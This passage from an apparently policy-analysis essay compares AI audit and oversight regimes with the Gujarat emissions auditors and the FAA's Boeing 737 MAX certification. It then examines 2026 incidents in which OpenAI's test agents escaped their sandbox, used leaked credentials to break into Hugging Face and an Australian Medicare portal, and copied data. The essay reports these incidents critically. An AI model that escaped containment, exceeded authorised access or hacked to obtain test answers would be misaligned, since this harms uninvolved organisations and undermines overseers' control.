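The best evidence on whether this arrangement distorts audits comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, where Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan ran a two-year randomised trial with the pollution regulator (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, 2013). Factories there had to hire and pay an outside auditor, who measured their emissions and reported to the regulator.

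The trial covered 473 factories, and the researchers chose about half at random for a different system. They assigned auditors to these factories at random, so neither side could choose the other, and a central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee. Other technicians then repeated a random sample of about a fifth of the measurements, a process called back-checking. In the second year, part of an auditor's pay also depended on how accurate their measurements were.

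Under the ordinary system, auditors tended to report readings just below the legal limit, even when true emissions were well above it, as they often were. Their reports showed 7 per cent of factories breaking the standard for particulate matter, whereas back-checks found that 59 per cent did. Auditors in the new system were about 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a reading complied. Some auditors worked in both groups of factories and were more truthful under the new rules, which is strong evidence that the false reports were due to incentives rather than the auditors' skill or character.

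The factories then cut their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations compared with factories under the ordinary system, mostly because the dirtiest ones reduced their emissions. Those factories had the most to lose from an honest report, because the regulator reserved its severe penalties for extreme violators.

The researchers introduced the changes together, so the trial can't show how much each one contributed. A government that copied only the central fund, for instance, should not expect the full effect.

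### From factory chimneys to frontier models

Frontier AI auditors face the same temptation as the Gujarati auditors to shade their reports towards what a paying client wants. The temptation may be stronger in AI, because a Gujarati auditor who lost a factory could look for another among hundreds, while an AI auditor has about five possible clients. AI auditors therefore seem likely to shade their reports as the Gujarati auditors did.

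The back-checks are harder to copy for AI audits. A technician who returns to a chimney can repeat the reading with the same kind of instrument and compare it with a legal limit. An AI auditor who reports that a developer "substantially complied" with its framework has made a judgment, and a second auditor might disagree in good faith. Some parts of an AI audit can still be checked by measurement. A government tester can count how many logged actions went unmonitored, or rerun a test of dangerous capabilities with the same software and computing budget. Where there is no settled test, a back-check could still reveal that the auditor never asked for the relevant records.

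Random assignment needs more than one qualified auditor, but even with only three firms, a developer could no longer reward a lenient one by rehiring it. The greater difficulty is that few people understand both auditing and frontier models, and many of those who do have worked for a developer or depend on one for access. METR and Redwood Research, which reviewed OpenAI's internal systems, are among the few organisations with relevant experience. Excluding candidates with conflicts of interest might leave nobody to draw at random. A state could then appoint the least conflicted candidate itself and publish its reasons, so the developer still wouldn't choose its own auditor.

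Central payment of auditors carries over best. Illinois already charges each large frontier developer a share of the cost of administering its law. It could collect audit fees in the same way and pay the auditors from a public account. The fee system and the law's trade secret protections would need little rewriting. Developers might object to admitting an auditor they had not chosen, but one they had chosen would see the same documents.

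The Gujarat trial is a poor guide to whether honest audits would make models safer, because the worst polluters there feared the regulator's penalties, while the highest fine in Illinois would hardly trouble a leading developer. There are too few developers for a state to run a comparable trial, so it would have to rely on the back-checks and on whether developers fixed what the auditors found. American aviation regulators have gone further than any of these laws by letting a manufacturer's own employees do much of the checking.

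### The FRONTIER Act

A federal law could replace or supplement the state regimes. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It would have required large frontier developers to hire licensed auditors every six months and give them full access to records, staff and systems, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). Companies that broke the rules could have faced penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. CAISI would have licensed the auditors, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

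This draft came closer to a regulatory market than any of the state laws, because it combined compulsory audits with government licences. However, IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, pointed out that it relied entirely on private audits after training and gave no federal agency a veto over releases.

The sponsors then split the draft into separate bills. The part on catastrophic risk became the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, which they introduced on 23 July. According to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, the duties grow with the size of the developer and include risk-management frameworks, independent audits and incident reports. The bill covers only developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations, which is the same threshold as in the state laws and ten times the European one. By the rule of thumb for training compute, a model with 200 billion parameters would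 need about 83 trillion training tokens to reach it.

The July version also gave federal officials an emergency power to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. According to a summary by the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026), a developer that received an order restricting its model could ask for a quick hearing, where the government would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. Congress would receive a copy of every order. Each violation could carry a penalty of up to $10 million a day. The bill would make this power the only way for federal officials to restrict a frontier model because of such a risk.

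Anthropic had none of these protections when officials used export controls against Fable 5 in June. The bill would have only partly prevented such use, since an administration could claim another reason for the controls, such as keeping technology from a foreign army.

### From a ceiling to a floor

The June draft would have barred states for three years from regulating how companies develop AI models, but not how people use them. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) quotes a safety group's complaint that the plan did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI". *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that critics of the preemption clause included Public Citizen, a consumer group, and the AFL-CIO, the main American trade union federation, while two technology trade associations supported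 the draft. Some conservatives also objected, including Chip Roy, a Texas Republican, who called federal preemption a "non-starter".

The FRONTIER Act had a narrower clause, and the published descriptions give no end date for it. Section 9(b) would have barred states from placing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning openness about risk, third-party audits or incident reports. Illinois could not have responded to a disappointing first round of audits by requiring the state to choose the auditors. People could also have disputed whether "new" covered the audits that Illinois had already enacted but that would not start until 2028.

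On 19 November Trahan released a summary of a revised bill with floor preemption, under which federal law sets a minimum and stricter state laws survive. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reported ten days later that she had not yet released the full text. The wording matters because it isn't always obvious which of two laws is more protective. A state law with a 72-hour deadline for a narrow class of incidents may be stricter or laxer than a federal law with a 15-day deadline for a broad one.

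### One rule or fifty

One argument for a single national rule is that a model released in San Francisco is available in every state the same day, so a catastrophe would not be confined to the state whose rules had failed. It also seems odd for Illinois legislators to set the terms for companies based in California when most of the Americans affected can't vote in Illinois. A federal regime could pool the few qualified auditors and the officials able to check them. A single state would find it difficult to hire enough specialists to recheck even one audit a year.

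The industry's main argument is cost. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025, of which 131 became law. It estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, including $561 billion in extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI. Broadband Breakfast notes that the estimate depends on the group's own assumptions about adoption and productivity.

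Even if the estimate were right, it would have little bearing on this bill, because it covers state AI laws of every kind and only three states have laws like those the FRONTIER Act would displace. The same few large companies have to follow all three laws, which share much of their text. A company with over $500 million in revenue can meet the stricter deadline and send the same report to three offices. Illinois also lets developers comply by following a federal law that it judges at least equivalent, including on audits, so a state can reduce duplication without Congress taking away its powers.

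Defenders of state laws point out that the states acted first. When Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois signed SB 315, he said that Congress and the president should pass similar laws but had been "unwilling", the Daily Herald reported. In July 2025, the US Senate had voted 99 to 1 to drop a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December, Trump signed an order under which the Justice Department was to challenge such laws in court, according to *Trump and GOP Lawmakers Push for New National AI Legislation* (Lennett, 2026). If Congress had barred new state duties in 2025, a federal bill would have no compulsory audits to build on.

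States can try audit rules in sequence. Illinois's first audits will show whether enough competent auditors exist and how much developers redact, and New York or Congress can then write a better rule. The usual argument for state experiments is that other states can compare the results, but that works less well here than in road safety. A developer will probably adopt one set of procedures that satisfies the strictest state and use it everywhere, which would leave no state to serve as a comparison.

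A federal floor keeps that possibility and gives people in the other 47 states minimum protection. But it gives the industry less reason to support the bill, since companies that accepted federal audits would still have to watch every state legislature. On balance, the floor seems better while nobody knows which kind of audit works. A full ban on new state duties would be easier to defend once a federal regulator had shown it could revise its own rules when they failed.

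According to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026), Obernolte had hoped for a committee hearing in November on a package combining several AI bills, and possibly a vote by the whole House in December. Democrats won the House in the midterm election, which may help Trahan's version in the next Congress. Unless both chambers pass the present bill first, it will lapse on 3 January 2027, two days after New York's law takes effect.

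## Boeing, the FAA and the 737 MAX

Illinois and California rely on outside auditors to check developers, whereas the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates civil aircraft in the United States, lets a manufacturer's own employees do much of the checking. Amodei named the FAA as a model when he called for binding regulation of AI, according to the Los Angeles Times column. The agency's best-known failure concerns the Boeing 737 MAX, two of which crashed within five months, killing 346 people. Unlike most of the AI cases, this one can be followed from approval through the crashes to a new law and the end of a criminal case.

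### Employees who certify for the government

A new type of airliner can't carry passengers until the FAA has certified its design. Federal law lets the agency delegate the necessary examination and testing to qualified private parties. Under its Organization Designation Authorization programme, the FAA gives this power to a company, which selects employees to judge on the agency's behalf whether a design meets the rules. At Boeing these employees were called authorised representatives. Boeing paid them, but in this work their duty was to the FAA.

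The agency had used individual private engineers in this way for decades before it created the company-wide programme in 2005. Congress expanded delegation with a law signed on 5 October 2018, 24 days before the first crash. The law required the FAA to delegate fully the functions listed in a company's approved manual, unless the agency later found a safety reason to limit them. One argument for delegation was staffing. Dan Elwell, then the FAA's acting head, told senators in 2019 that the agency would need about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion to do all the work itself.

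The other argument for delegation was that manufacturers know their aircraft best. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), a study by experts from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, notes that most aviation authorities delegate and gain "a pool of expertise" by doing so. It did not find delegation unsafe in itself. Over the previous five years, airliners worldwide had only one fatal crash for every 2.5 to 3 million flights.

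But the FAA had few staff to oversee the work it delegated. Boeing's certification organisation had about 1,500 people, while the FAA office that supervised it had 45, including 24 engineers. That left two technical staff for each Boeing aircraft programme, some of them new to the work. The office also had to make the judgments the FAA had not delegated.

### What Boeing knew about MCAS

The 737 MAX was an update of an aircraft first certified in 1967. Its new, larger engines made it less stable in some conditions, so Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). MCAS could move the horizontal stabiliser at the tail to push the aircraft's nose down without a command from the pilots. It relied on only one of the aircraft's two sensors that measured the wing's angle to the oncoming air. A faulty reading could therefore make MCAS push the nose down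 when nothing was wrong, and again after the pilots corrected it.

Boeing had early evidence of the danger. In November 2012, one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond to a false activation of MCAS in a simulator and found the result "catastrophic", according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). Boeing's design assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds, in line with FAA guidance. MCAS moved the stabiliser by 0.27 degrees a second, so it would move it little more than one degree in four seconds but could move it more than twice as far in ten. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found no studies to support the four-second figure.

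Boeing also had a commercial reason to draw little attention to MCAS. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required simulator training for pilots moving from the previous 737. Southwest had 200 aircraft on firm order. In June 2013, Boeing employees planned to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because calling it a new function might have a "greater certification and training impact". An authorised representative agreed to the plan.

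In March 2016, Boeing managers approved a redesign that gave MCAS more power to move the stabiliser at low speeds. Hours later, the company asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the pilots' operations manual. The officials who agreed learned of the redesign only after the first crash. The House committee could not establish whether Boeing had coordinated the two steps.

Even inside Boeing, the knowledge was scattered. Michael Teal, the chief project engineer, told the committee that when he approved the redesign he did not know that MCAS used a single sensor, that it could activate repeatedly, or that a test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to react. The people who knew of the danger were not the ones who approved the design, whereas those who argue for delegation usually treat the company as one well-informed party.

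### What reached the FAA

The FAA initially let Boeing accept about 40 per cent of the project's certification plans itself, and it delegated more later. It first reserved review of the MCAS safety documents for its own engineers, then delegated that too. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that the FAA's technical staff would not have learned from Boeing's submissions which signals MCAS used or how far it could move the stabiliser. Boeing spread its description of MCAS over several documents and did not update some of them after the redesign. The FAA received only a summary of the hazard analysis, too late to influence the design.

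The reviewers believed that FAA involvement would probably have led to a safer design. They were judging with hindsight, but an engineer could spot the main flaw without it. In 2015, an authorised representative asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. In June 2016, after a test flight in which MCAS worked against the pilot, colleagues dismissed a representative's concerns about faulty readings, and he did not raise them with the FAA.

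At least four representatives knew about the ten-second test, but the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found no evidence that any of them reported it. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39 per cent of the representatives who replied said they perceived undue pressure, and 29 per cent feared consequences if they reported it. Withholding information did not always break a rule, and Boeing told the committee that it had no duty to give the FAA the internal documents recording the test.

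The committee blames regulatory capture for the FAA's weak oversight. Its best evidence is that FAA managers sided with Boeing against their own technical experts, including over lightning protection on another aircraft, the 787. In a draft survey of the agency's safety staff, 43 per cent of those who replied thought the FAA delegated too much. Democratic staff wrote the committee's report, but the international review, which the FAA commissioned, also found that too little information reached the agency's engineers. Capture may help explain why the FAA delegated so much, but it explains less about MCAS, because the experts hadn't been told the important facts and so had few objections for managers to overrule.

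### Two crashes

On 28 October 2018, a Lion Air 737 MAX with a newly fitted, faulty sensor flew to Jakarta. MCAS pushed its nose down, and the crew regained control only after an off-duty pilot in the cockpit told them to cut power to the stabiliser. The captain did not record this in the maintenance log. A different crew flew the aircraft the next day, and MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times before the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

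The airline's maintenance and record-keeping therefore played some part. So did the failure of an alert meant to warn pilots when the two sensors disagreed. Boeing had learned in August 2017 that the alert did not work on most of the fleet. It planned, with the agreement of an authorised representative, to delay the repair until 2020, and had delivered about 200 aircraft with the fault by the time of the crash.

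After the first crash, the FAA ordered revised instructions for pilots, and the aircraft kept flying. On 10 March 2019, a false reading triggered MCAS four times on an Ethiopian Airlines flight, which crashed six minutes after take-off, killing 157 people. China, the European Union and Canada grounded the aircraft before the FAA did so on 13 March. The FAA had undisputed power to act after the first crash, but it still did not adequately understand the aircraft it had certified. In its later review, the FAA (2021) listed the single sensor and the repeated commands as the first two safety issues.

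Boeing and the FAA suggested that the certification had complied with the regulations. If they were right, the rules were inadequate. The international reviewers wrote more generally that, as systems become more complex, complying with every rule does not necessarily make an aircraft safe.

### What Congress and the FAA changed

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. Manufacturers must now disclose safety-critical information to the FAA, including details of systems that can move an aircraft's controls without a pilot's command. The FAA must individually approve the employees who certify on its behalf, and must assign its own specialists to advise them. It must also check a company's assumptions about how pilots will react before it delegates judgments on critical new design features. The act forbids companies to interfere with employees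 who certify for the FAA and extends whistleblower protection to manufacturers' staff.

These rules address the failures over MCAS quite directly, but pressure on employees is hard to remove by law. In February 2024, an expert panel set up under the act found that Boeing had reorganised its certification unit in a way that made retaliation harder, but warned that managers could still retaliate through pay and the ranking of staff for furloughs.

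The FAA also took over from Boeing the task of certifying that each finished aircraft matches its approved design and is safe to fly. It did this for the 737 MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022, after production problems. In September 2025, it let Boeing issue some of these certificates again, with the company and the agency alternating weeks. This is a sensible way to restore delegation, because the FAA can compare what its inspectors find in their weeks with what Boeing reports in its own. But the task involves checking aircraft against an approved design, and the approved design itself had failed in the crashes.

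### The families in court

In January 2021, the Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiracy to defraud the United States, alleging that two employees had deliberately misled the FAA about MCAS. The same day, the department filed an agreement to defer the company's prosecution, in which Boeing admitted responsibility. A jury later acquitted the only employee to stand trial. A representative of the Ethiopian Airlines victims' families had asked about the case in February 2020, and the department had replied that Boeing was not under criminal investigation. It later apologised, according to *In re Naoise Connolly Ryan* (2026), a ruling in the case by the Fifth Circuit appeal court.

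The Crime Victims' Rights Act gives anyone directly and proximately harmed by a federal crime the right to confer with prosecutors and to be told about such agreements in time. The Department of Justice had assumed that the act did not cover the families, because the crime it had charged was deceiving a government agency. In October 2022, Judge Reed O'Connor ruled that more than a dozen relatives and representatives of the dead were crime victims, according to the department's *United States v. The Boeing Company*. He later found that the department had violated their right to confer, through legal error rather than bad faith, but held that he had no authority to change the agreement.

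With this recognition, the families could be heard in court but could not control the result. In May 2024, the department found that Boeing had broken the agreement by failing to run an adequate anti-fraud programme. O'Connor rejected a proposed guilty plea that December. The department then agreed not to prosecute, in return for $1.1 billion and remedial measures, and asked him to dismiss the charge. Fortune (2025) reported that he did so in November 2025, although he thought the new agreement did not hold Boeing accountable enough to keep passengers safe. He held that a court could not refuse a dismissal merely because it disagreed with the department about the public interest.

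In March 2026, the Fifth Circuit rejected the families' appeals. It held that their challenge to the 2021 agreement was moot because Boeing's breach had released the department from the agreement, and that the court had no jurisdiction to review the merits of the dismissal. The families asked the full court to reconsider, complaining of a "mootness" loophole for corporate defendants (Chiem, 2026, *737 Max Families Ask Full 5th Circ. To Weigh DOJ-Boeing Deal*). Their complaint seems fair, since Boeing's breach had put an improperly negotiated agreement beyond challenge. The court refused in May (Curley, 2026, *5th Circ. Won't Rehear DOJ's Dropped Boeing Criminal Case*). Most families had separately settled civil claims against Boeing, which compensated them but spared the company a public trial over what it had known.

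### Lessons for AI

The staffing argument for delegation is weaker in AI than in aviation. Elwell's 10,000 employees would have had to cover an entire industry, whereas the United States has about five frontier developers. The argument from knowledge is at least as strong in AI, but the 737 MAX shows that a regulator needs expertise even to decide what to delegate. The FAA delegated the MCAS documents without understanding why they mattered. It would also have helped the FAA to know about the Southwest contract, which set Boeing's interests against the public's on pilot training. An AI regulator should ask about such incentives before it lets a developer judge its own model.

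The regulator's specialists also need to talk directly to the developer's engineers. Boeing's procedures required an authorised representative to try to settle a problem inside the company first, and to summarise in writing any technical conversation with the FAA. An outside evaluator at an AI company could face the same obstacle if every question had to go through a policy team. Teal's testimony suggests that senior managers may not know the answers.

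Employees who disagree with their company need protection and someone outside the company they can tell. The internal teams promised in the White House accord are in a weaker position than Boeing's representatives, who at least had a formal duty to the government. A law could give AI safety staff a similar duty and forbid retaliation against them. But the expert panel's warning about pay suggests that this would only partly work while the company sets their salaries.

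The families' case offers a more hopeful precedent for people abroad. Most of the dead were not Americans, but an American court recognised their relatives as victims of Boeing's deception of the FAA. If a developer lied to CAISI about a model that later caused a foreign port to close, the port's operator might argue that it was a victim too. It would still depend on prosecutors to bring a charge. An AI law could go further by giving victims notice and a hearing before a regulator settles with a developer, and a right to appeal if the regulator ignores them.

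Aviation's rules on modified aircraft let Boeing concentrate on what had changed since earlier 737s. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that this process dealt poorly with the combined effect of many changes. The EU's code of practice similarly excuses a developer from outside evaluation if its model is at least as safe as one that has already passed. This exemption is reasonable for a small update, but several small updates can add up to a very different model.

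Other features of aviation have no equivalent in AI. Aircraft engineers have settled methods for estimating how often a part will fail, and regulators set numerical limits. A "hazardous" failure of MCAS could have a probability of no more than one in 10 million. Boeing met this limit partly by counting a one-in-a-thousand chance that the aircraft would be in the relevant part of its flight range, which relaxed the limit for MCAS itself to one in 10,000. Because the limit and the calculation were written down, the reviewers were able to object that this factor was meant for choosing test flights. Nobody can yet calculate the probability that a frontier model will attack a target outside its task, so an AI regulator that copied aviation's limits would have no reliable estimate to compare with them.

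Aviation also moves more slowly than AI development. Boeing applied for certification in June 2012 and received it in March 2017, whereas OpenAI released Astra within a month of its first warning. The FAA missed a dangerous change despite having almost five years, so an AI regulator with a few weeks would need to see design changes as they happened.

The FAA can also refuse to certify an aircraft, and Boeing could not deliver the 737 MAX without its approval. The agency could therefore have insisted on answers about MCAS before certifying the plane. CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute have no such power, so a developer can release a model before answering their questions.

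## The Hugging Face and Medicare breaches, and what the victims could do

The organisations that OpenAI's agents broke into in the summer of 2026 started with much less to build on than the families of the 737 MAX victims, who had a federal charge and Boeing's own admission. They included Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Neither had any part in the tests OpenAI was running.

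On 18 June, an agent researching public spending on medicines for skin conditions found a way into a Medicare statistics portal and took non-public files. In July, agents taking a test of hacking skill got out of OpenAI's closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face's servers to look for the answers.

### Who found out, and when

Hugging Face itself noticed the intruder, and its security team stopped the activity with the help of its own AI models. The company told the public on 16 July, before anyone had established whose AI agents were responsible. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a security alert on 19 July led OpenAI's staff to the agents, and the next day they connected the agents to Hugging Face. Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026) adds that OpenAI learned it was responsible when it asked Hugging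 Face to revoke some credentials and found that Hugging Face had already done so.

Nobody noticed the Medicare breach for almost two months. OpenAI found it while reviewing older training and evaluation runs after the Hugging Face attack, and its security team had recorded it by 12 August. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives a timeline of the later steps, based on almost 100 pages of emails and texts that a minister tabled in parliament at a senator's request.

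OpenAI's email arrived at 2.42 a.m. on 10 September, in an inbox meant for security tip-offs from the public. Staff checked that inbox once a day and opened the email almost 36 hours after it came. The news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office. Services Australia did not contact OpenAI for details until 22 September, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026).

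| | Hugging Face | Services Australia |
|---|---|---|
| Breach | 10–13 July | 18 June |
| Who noticed first | Hugging Face | OpenAI, in a later review |
| When OpenAI knew | 20 July | By 12 August |
| When OpenAI told the victim | By 21 July | 10 September |
| When the public knew | 16 July from Hugging Face; 21 July from OpenAI about its own role | 24 September, from the prime minister |
| From OpenAI's knowledge to notice | About a day | At least 29 days |

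The government therefore learned of the breach 84 days after it happened, counting from the American date of the breach to the Australian date of the email, or 83 days on either country's calendar alone. The government was also slow, but its nine days are a small part of the total.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, later said the company waited because it wanted to understand more of the facts. This is a poor excuse, since Services Australia could have closed the hole in its portal without knowing why the agent had used it. OpenAI had also shown in July, after the Hugging Face attack, that it could share preliminary findings within a day. However, Hugging Face had already made that attack public, so OpenAI had little to gain by staying silent.

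The notice was also wrong about credentials. OpenAI wrote in the email that it had found no evidence that the model accessed them. IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) reproduces the company's fuller statement from the end of September, which lists credentials among the things the model retrieved. An agency that trusted the email might have left stolen credentials in use for another two and a half weeks.

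### Whose data the agents reached

OpenAI's own review found no sign that the agents saw anyone's medical records, though that would be weak evidence alone. News' *OpenAI apologizes to Australia over unauthorized AI access to government websites* (2026) reported that Australian officials also said the portal holds only aggregate statistics and is separate from the systems that handle people's claims. If that is correct, there were no patients to notify.

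OpenAI's models had reached three other Australian bodies: the New South Wales crime statistics bureau, the Victorian health department and the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. In Victoria, agents used an exposed access key to retrieve survey statistics. At the institute, they tried and failed to get past access controls, and the material they downloaded appears to have been public.

The agents started with 14 working Hugging Face user credentials that were exposed on the internet, and they also used accounts on four other services. At Hugging Face, they obtained credentials for many of the company's production systems and what OpenAI calls limited private data. Some agents copied private test data into a public dataset. In a post updated in July, OpenAI (2026) promised to notify the owners of affected services directly, but it did not mention notifying the people whose accounts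 the agents had used.

### What the victims received

Hugging Face got information and technical help from OpenAI. The two companies investigated the attack together, and OpenAI contributed to Hugging Face's post-mortem. OpenAI also admitted Hugging Face to a programme that gives security teams access to OpenAI's cyber capabilities, and it shut down and encrypted the research model mainly responsible for the attack. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, said he was grateful for the collaboration. Fortune (2026) reported that an employee who worked on the post-mortem said the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

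OpenAI has not mentioned any payment to Hugging Face, and there is no public sign that Hugging Face has sued. Hugging Face may have decided that help was more useful than money. A company that hosts AI models also has business reasons to stay on good terms with their makers, much as Anthropic had reasons to be polite to the officials who had shut off its product.

OpenAI apologised to Australia. Its *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) concedes that the models accessed government websites in ways they "were not authorised to" and that the company should have responded better. OpenAI offered the affected agencies technical support and promised an Australian task force with independent experts. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, described the direct consequences as minor, and his government has not announced a claim for compensation.

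A state can also summon people to explain themselves, though it can't easily force a foreigner to attend. Australia's parliamentary inquiry into AI called the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs Called To Appear At Australian AI Probe* (2026). Altman declined and sent Kwon, who appeared in Sydney on 6 October. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) suggests that Altman would have drawn far more coverage.

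Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reported that Kwon agreed at the hearing that the breach "might not have been discovered" if OpenAI had not reported it. By then, OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents in which its agents did things nobody intended. It was spending over $500,000 a day to search some 50 petabytes of records for more incidents, using about 7,000 processors. Anthropic said it had found no cases involving Australian government websites. ČT24's *Austrálie zpřísní dohled nad umělou inteligencí, reaguje na incident spojený s OpenAI* reported that both companies told the inquiry they would welcome compulsory reporting, and conceded that they currently decide for themselves whether to disclose an incident.

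The size of that search matters in deciding whether to leave detection to the victims. Hugging Face's specialists caught the intruder, but a public agency with a statistics website did not. A small clinic or a port would probably do no better, and the records it would need to find out what happened are on the developer's computers.

### Who investigated

METR and Redwood Research, the two safety organisations that also reviewed OpenAI's internal systems, published a 91-page analysis of the Hugging Face attack on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's own report. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to do the work and limited it to the events of 7 to 13 July. OpenAI had said beforehand that the two organisations would assess the models' behaviour, inform its own report and publish the terms of their engagement.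 Most of the evidence was OpenAI's records of its agents' actions, so the investigators depended on the company they were investigating for access.

The dates chosen were sensible for a study of how the agents worked together, but they excluded most of what a victim would want to know. The warnings that OpenAI missed came in May and June, and Hugging Face was notified on about 21 July. On both matters the public has mainly OpenAI's own account, though it is fairly candid.

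The Australian government's "rapid review" was not fully independent either. The prime minister's department ran it with several other bodies, including Services Australia, the agency that had missed the breach and left the email unopened. Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026) notes that the government published the 18 recommendations in November but not the findings. Albanese suggested this was for national security reasons. Without the findings, nobody outside the government can check the deputy prime minister Richard Marles's claim that the report made clear Australia's cybersecurity protections were "really good".

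### Suing for negligence or for a faulty product

Someone who sues for negligence must prove that the defendant owed them a duty of care, breached it and thereby caused their loss. Hugging Face would find causation unusually easy to prove, because OpenAI has admitted that its agents carried out the attack.

It would also have good evidence of a breach. OpenAI reports that an agent first gained unintended internet access on 26 May, and that around then an internal team saw disallowed internet access and agents leaving one another messages. On 5 July, after the agents' activity had caused an outage, OpenAI opened a security incident. It blocked one known route, later rebuilt the affected system, and then resumed the hacking tests. The people who handled the incident did not realise how much the agents had been communicating. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*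 (2026) describes OpenAI as having missed and failed to act on several warnings.

OpenAI could answer that the agents used previously unknown flaws and that the attack was, in its own word, "unprecedented". This defence seems weak for the Hugging Face attack, which began days after the security incident. It is stronger for the Medicare breach on 18 June, when the main warning was what one team had seen in late May.

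Duty and loss are harder to prove. No court is known to have decided whether a company that tests an AI model owes a duty to every organisation whose network the model might reach. Many American courts also reject negligence claims for financial loss without injury or property damage. Hugging Face might argue that an intruder with full control of its servers had damaged them, but Services Australia lost mostly staff time. Calder's victim, the port operator in the earlier example, would have the same difficulty, since a closed port loses money even if its equipment is intact.

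A defendant can also blame the victim's own security. Kwon called the Services Australia breach "not super-sophisticated" and said Australian organisations should invest more in protecting their websites. He had a point about the access key in Victoria, which somebody had left exposed, and a court can reduce an award for that sort of carelessness. But weak security does not excuse the intrusion, and a public agency can hardly be expected to prepare for a company losing control of an experiment.

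Under product liability, a claimant does not have to prove carelessness, but the law generally applies only to products that a company has put on the market. The model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. The European directive on faulty products would not help organisations like these either.

These laws fit injured customers better. In July a former pastor sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT's medical advice had dissuaded him from seeking emergency care shortly before he entered intensive care with blood clots in his lungs. Medical Economics' *Pastor sues OpenAI over ChatGPT medical advice* (2026) reports that he claims negligence, among other things, and wants the court to suspend the company's health service until it has been independently assessed. Lina Khan writes that several judges have allowed suits against AI companies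 to go ahead. At that stage a judge normally assumes that the claimant's facts are true, so these rulings mean that the claims are possible, not that the companies are liable. Khan does not cite a case in which a model broke into a stranger's network.

### A break-in that nobody intended

If a person had done what the agents did, prosecutors would have had a straightforward case. The main American statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, applies to someone who intentionally enters a computer without authorisation, and lets some victims sue. OpenAI says it did not intend either breach, and no evidence has emerged that an employee chose the targets.

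One of the agents recorded in its reasoning that using a leaked credential to attack Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized" and potentially outside its intended scope. In a human hacker's notes, that would be close to a confession. But an AI agent can't be a defendant, so a prosecutor would have to persuade a court to attribute the agent's reasoning to the company, or find a person at OpenAI who knew what was happening and let it continue. Khan wants officials to hold AI executives to account immediately for what their systems did. She is right that executives can be personally liable, but in a case that depends on intent, one team's observation in late May is weak evidence against them.

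In Australia, no one tested the question. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reported that the agent had not broken any current law. But according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, the Australian Federal Police told the inquiry only that it had not begun an investigation because it had received no formal report of a crime. The government, as the victim, could have made one. It wants AI companies to train their models in Australia, which may have made a prosecution less attractive. When a journalist asked whether OpenAI had escaped charges because it had technically broken no law, Albanese did not answer directly.

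The government's review suggested an offence that would not depend on intent. A company would commit it by developing a model that engages in harmful conduct and failing to take reasonable steps to prevent the harm. Tony Burke, the home affairs minister, said no one should ever be able to argue that "someone didn't know the computer was loaded". Under such a law, prosecutors could have relied directly on OpenAI's missed warnings. They would still have to establish what steps are reasonable when a company tests a frontier model, and developers employ the people who know most about that.

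For now, the recommendation is only that officials consider the offence. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher, argues for criminal liability because AI companies are so rich that it is "almost impossible to fine them enough". He may be right about the leading companies, but convicting only the company would also lead to a fine. His argument therefore works only if the law applies to the people in charge, as he wants.

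### The Federal Trade Commission and the states

A public authority can bring a case that a victim can't afford, and it can demand documents before it sues. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, has opened an investigation into several leading AI companies over possible unfair or deceptive practices. The law firm Baker Botts expects the investigation to compel executives to testify and companies to hand over records (*Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy*, 2026). The testimony and records could reveal the evidence OpenAI's chosen investigators were not asked to look for.

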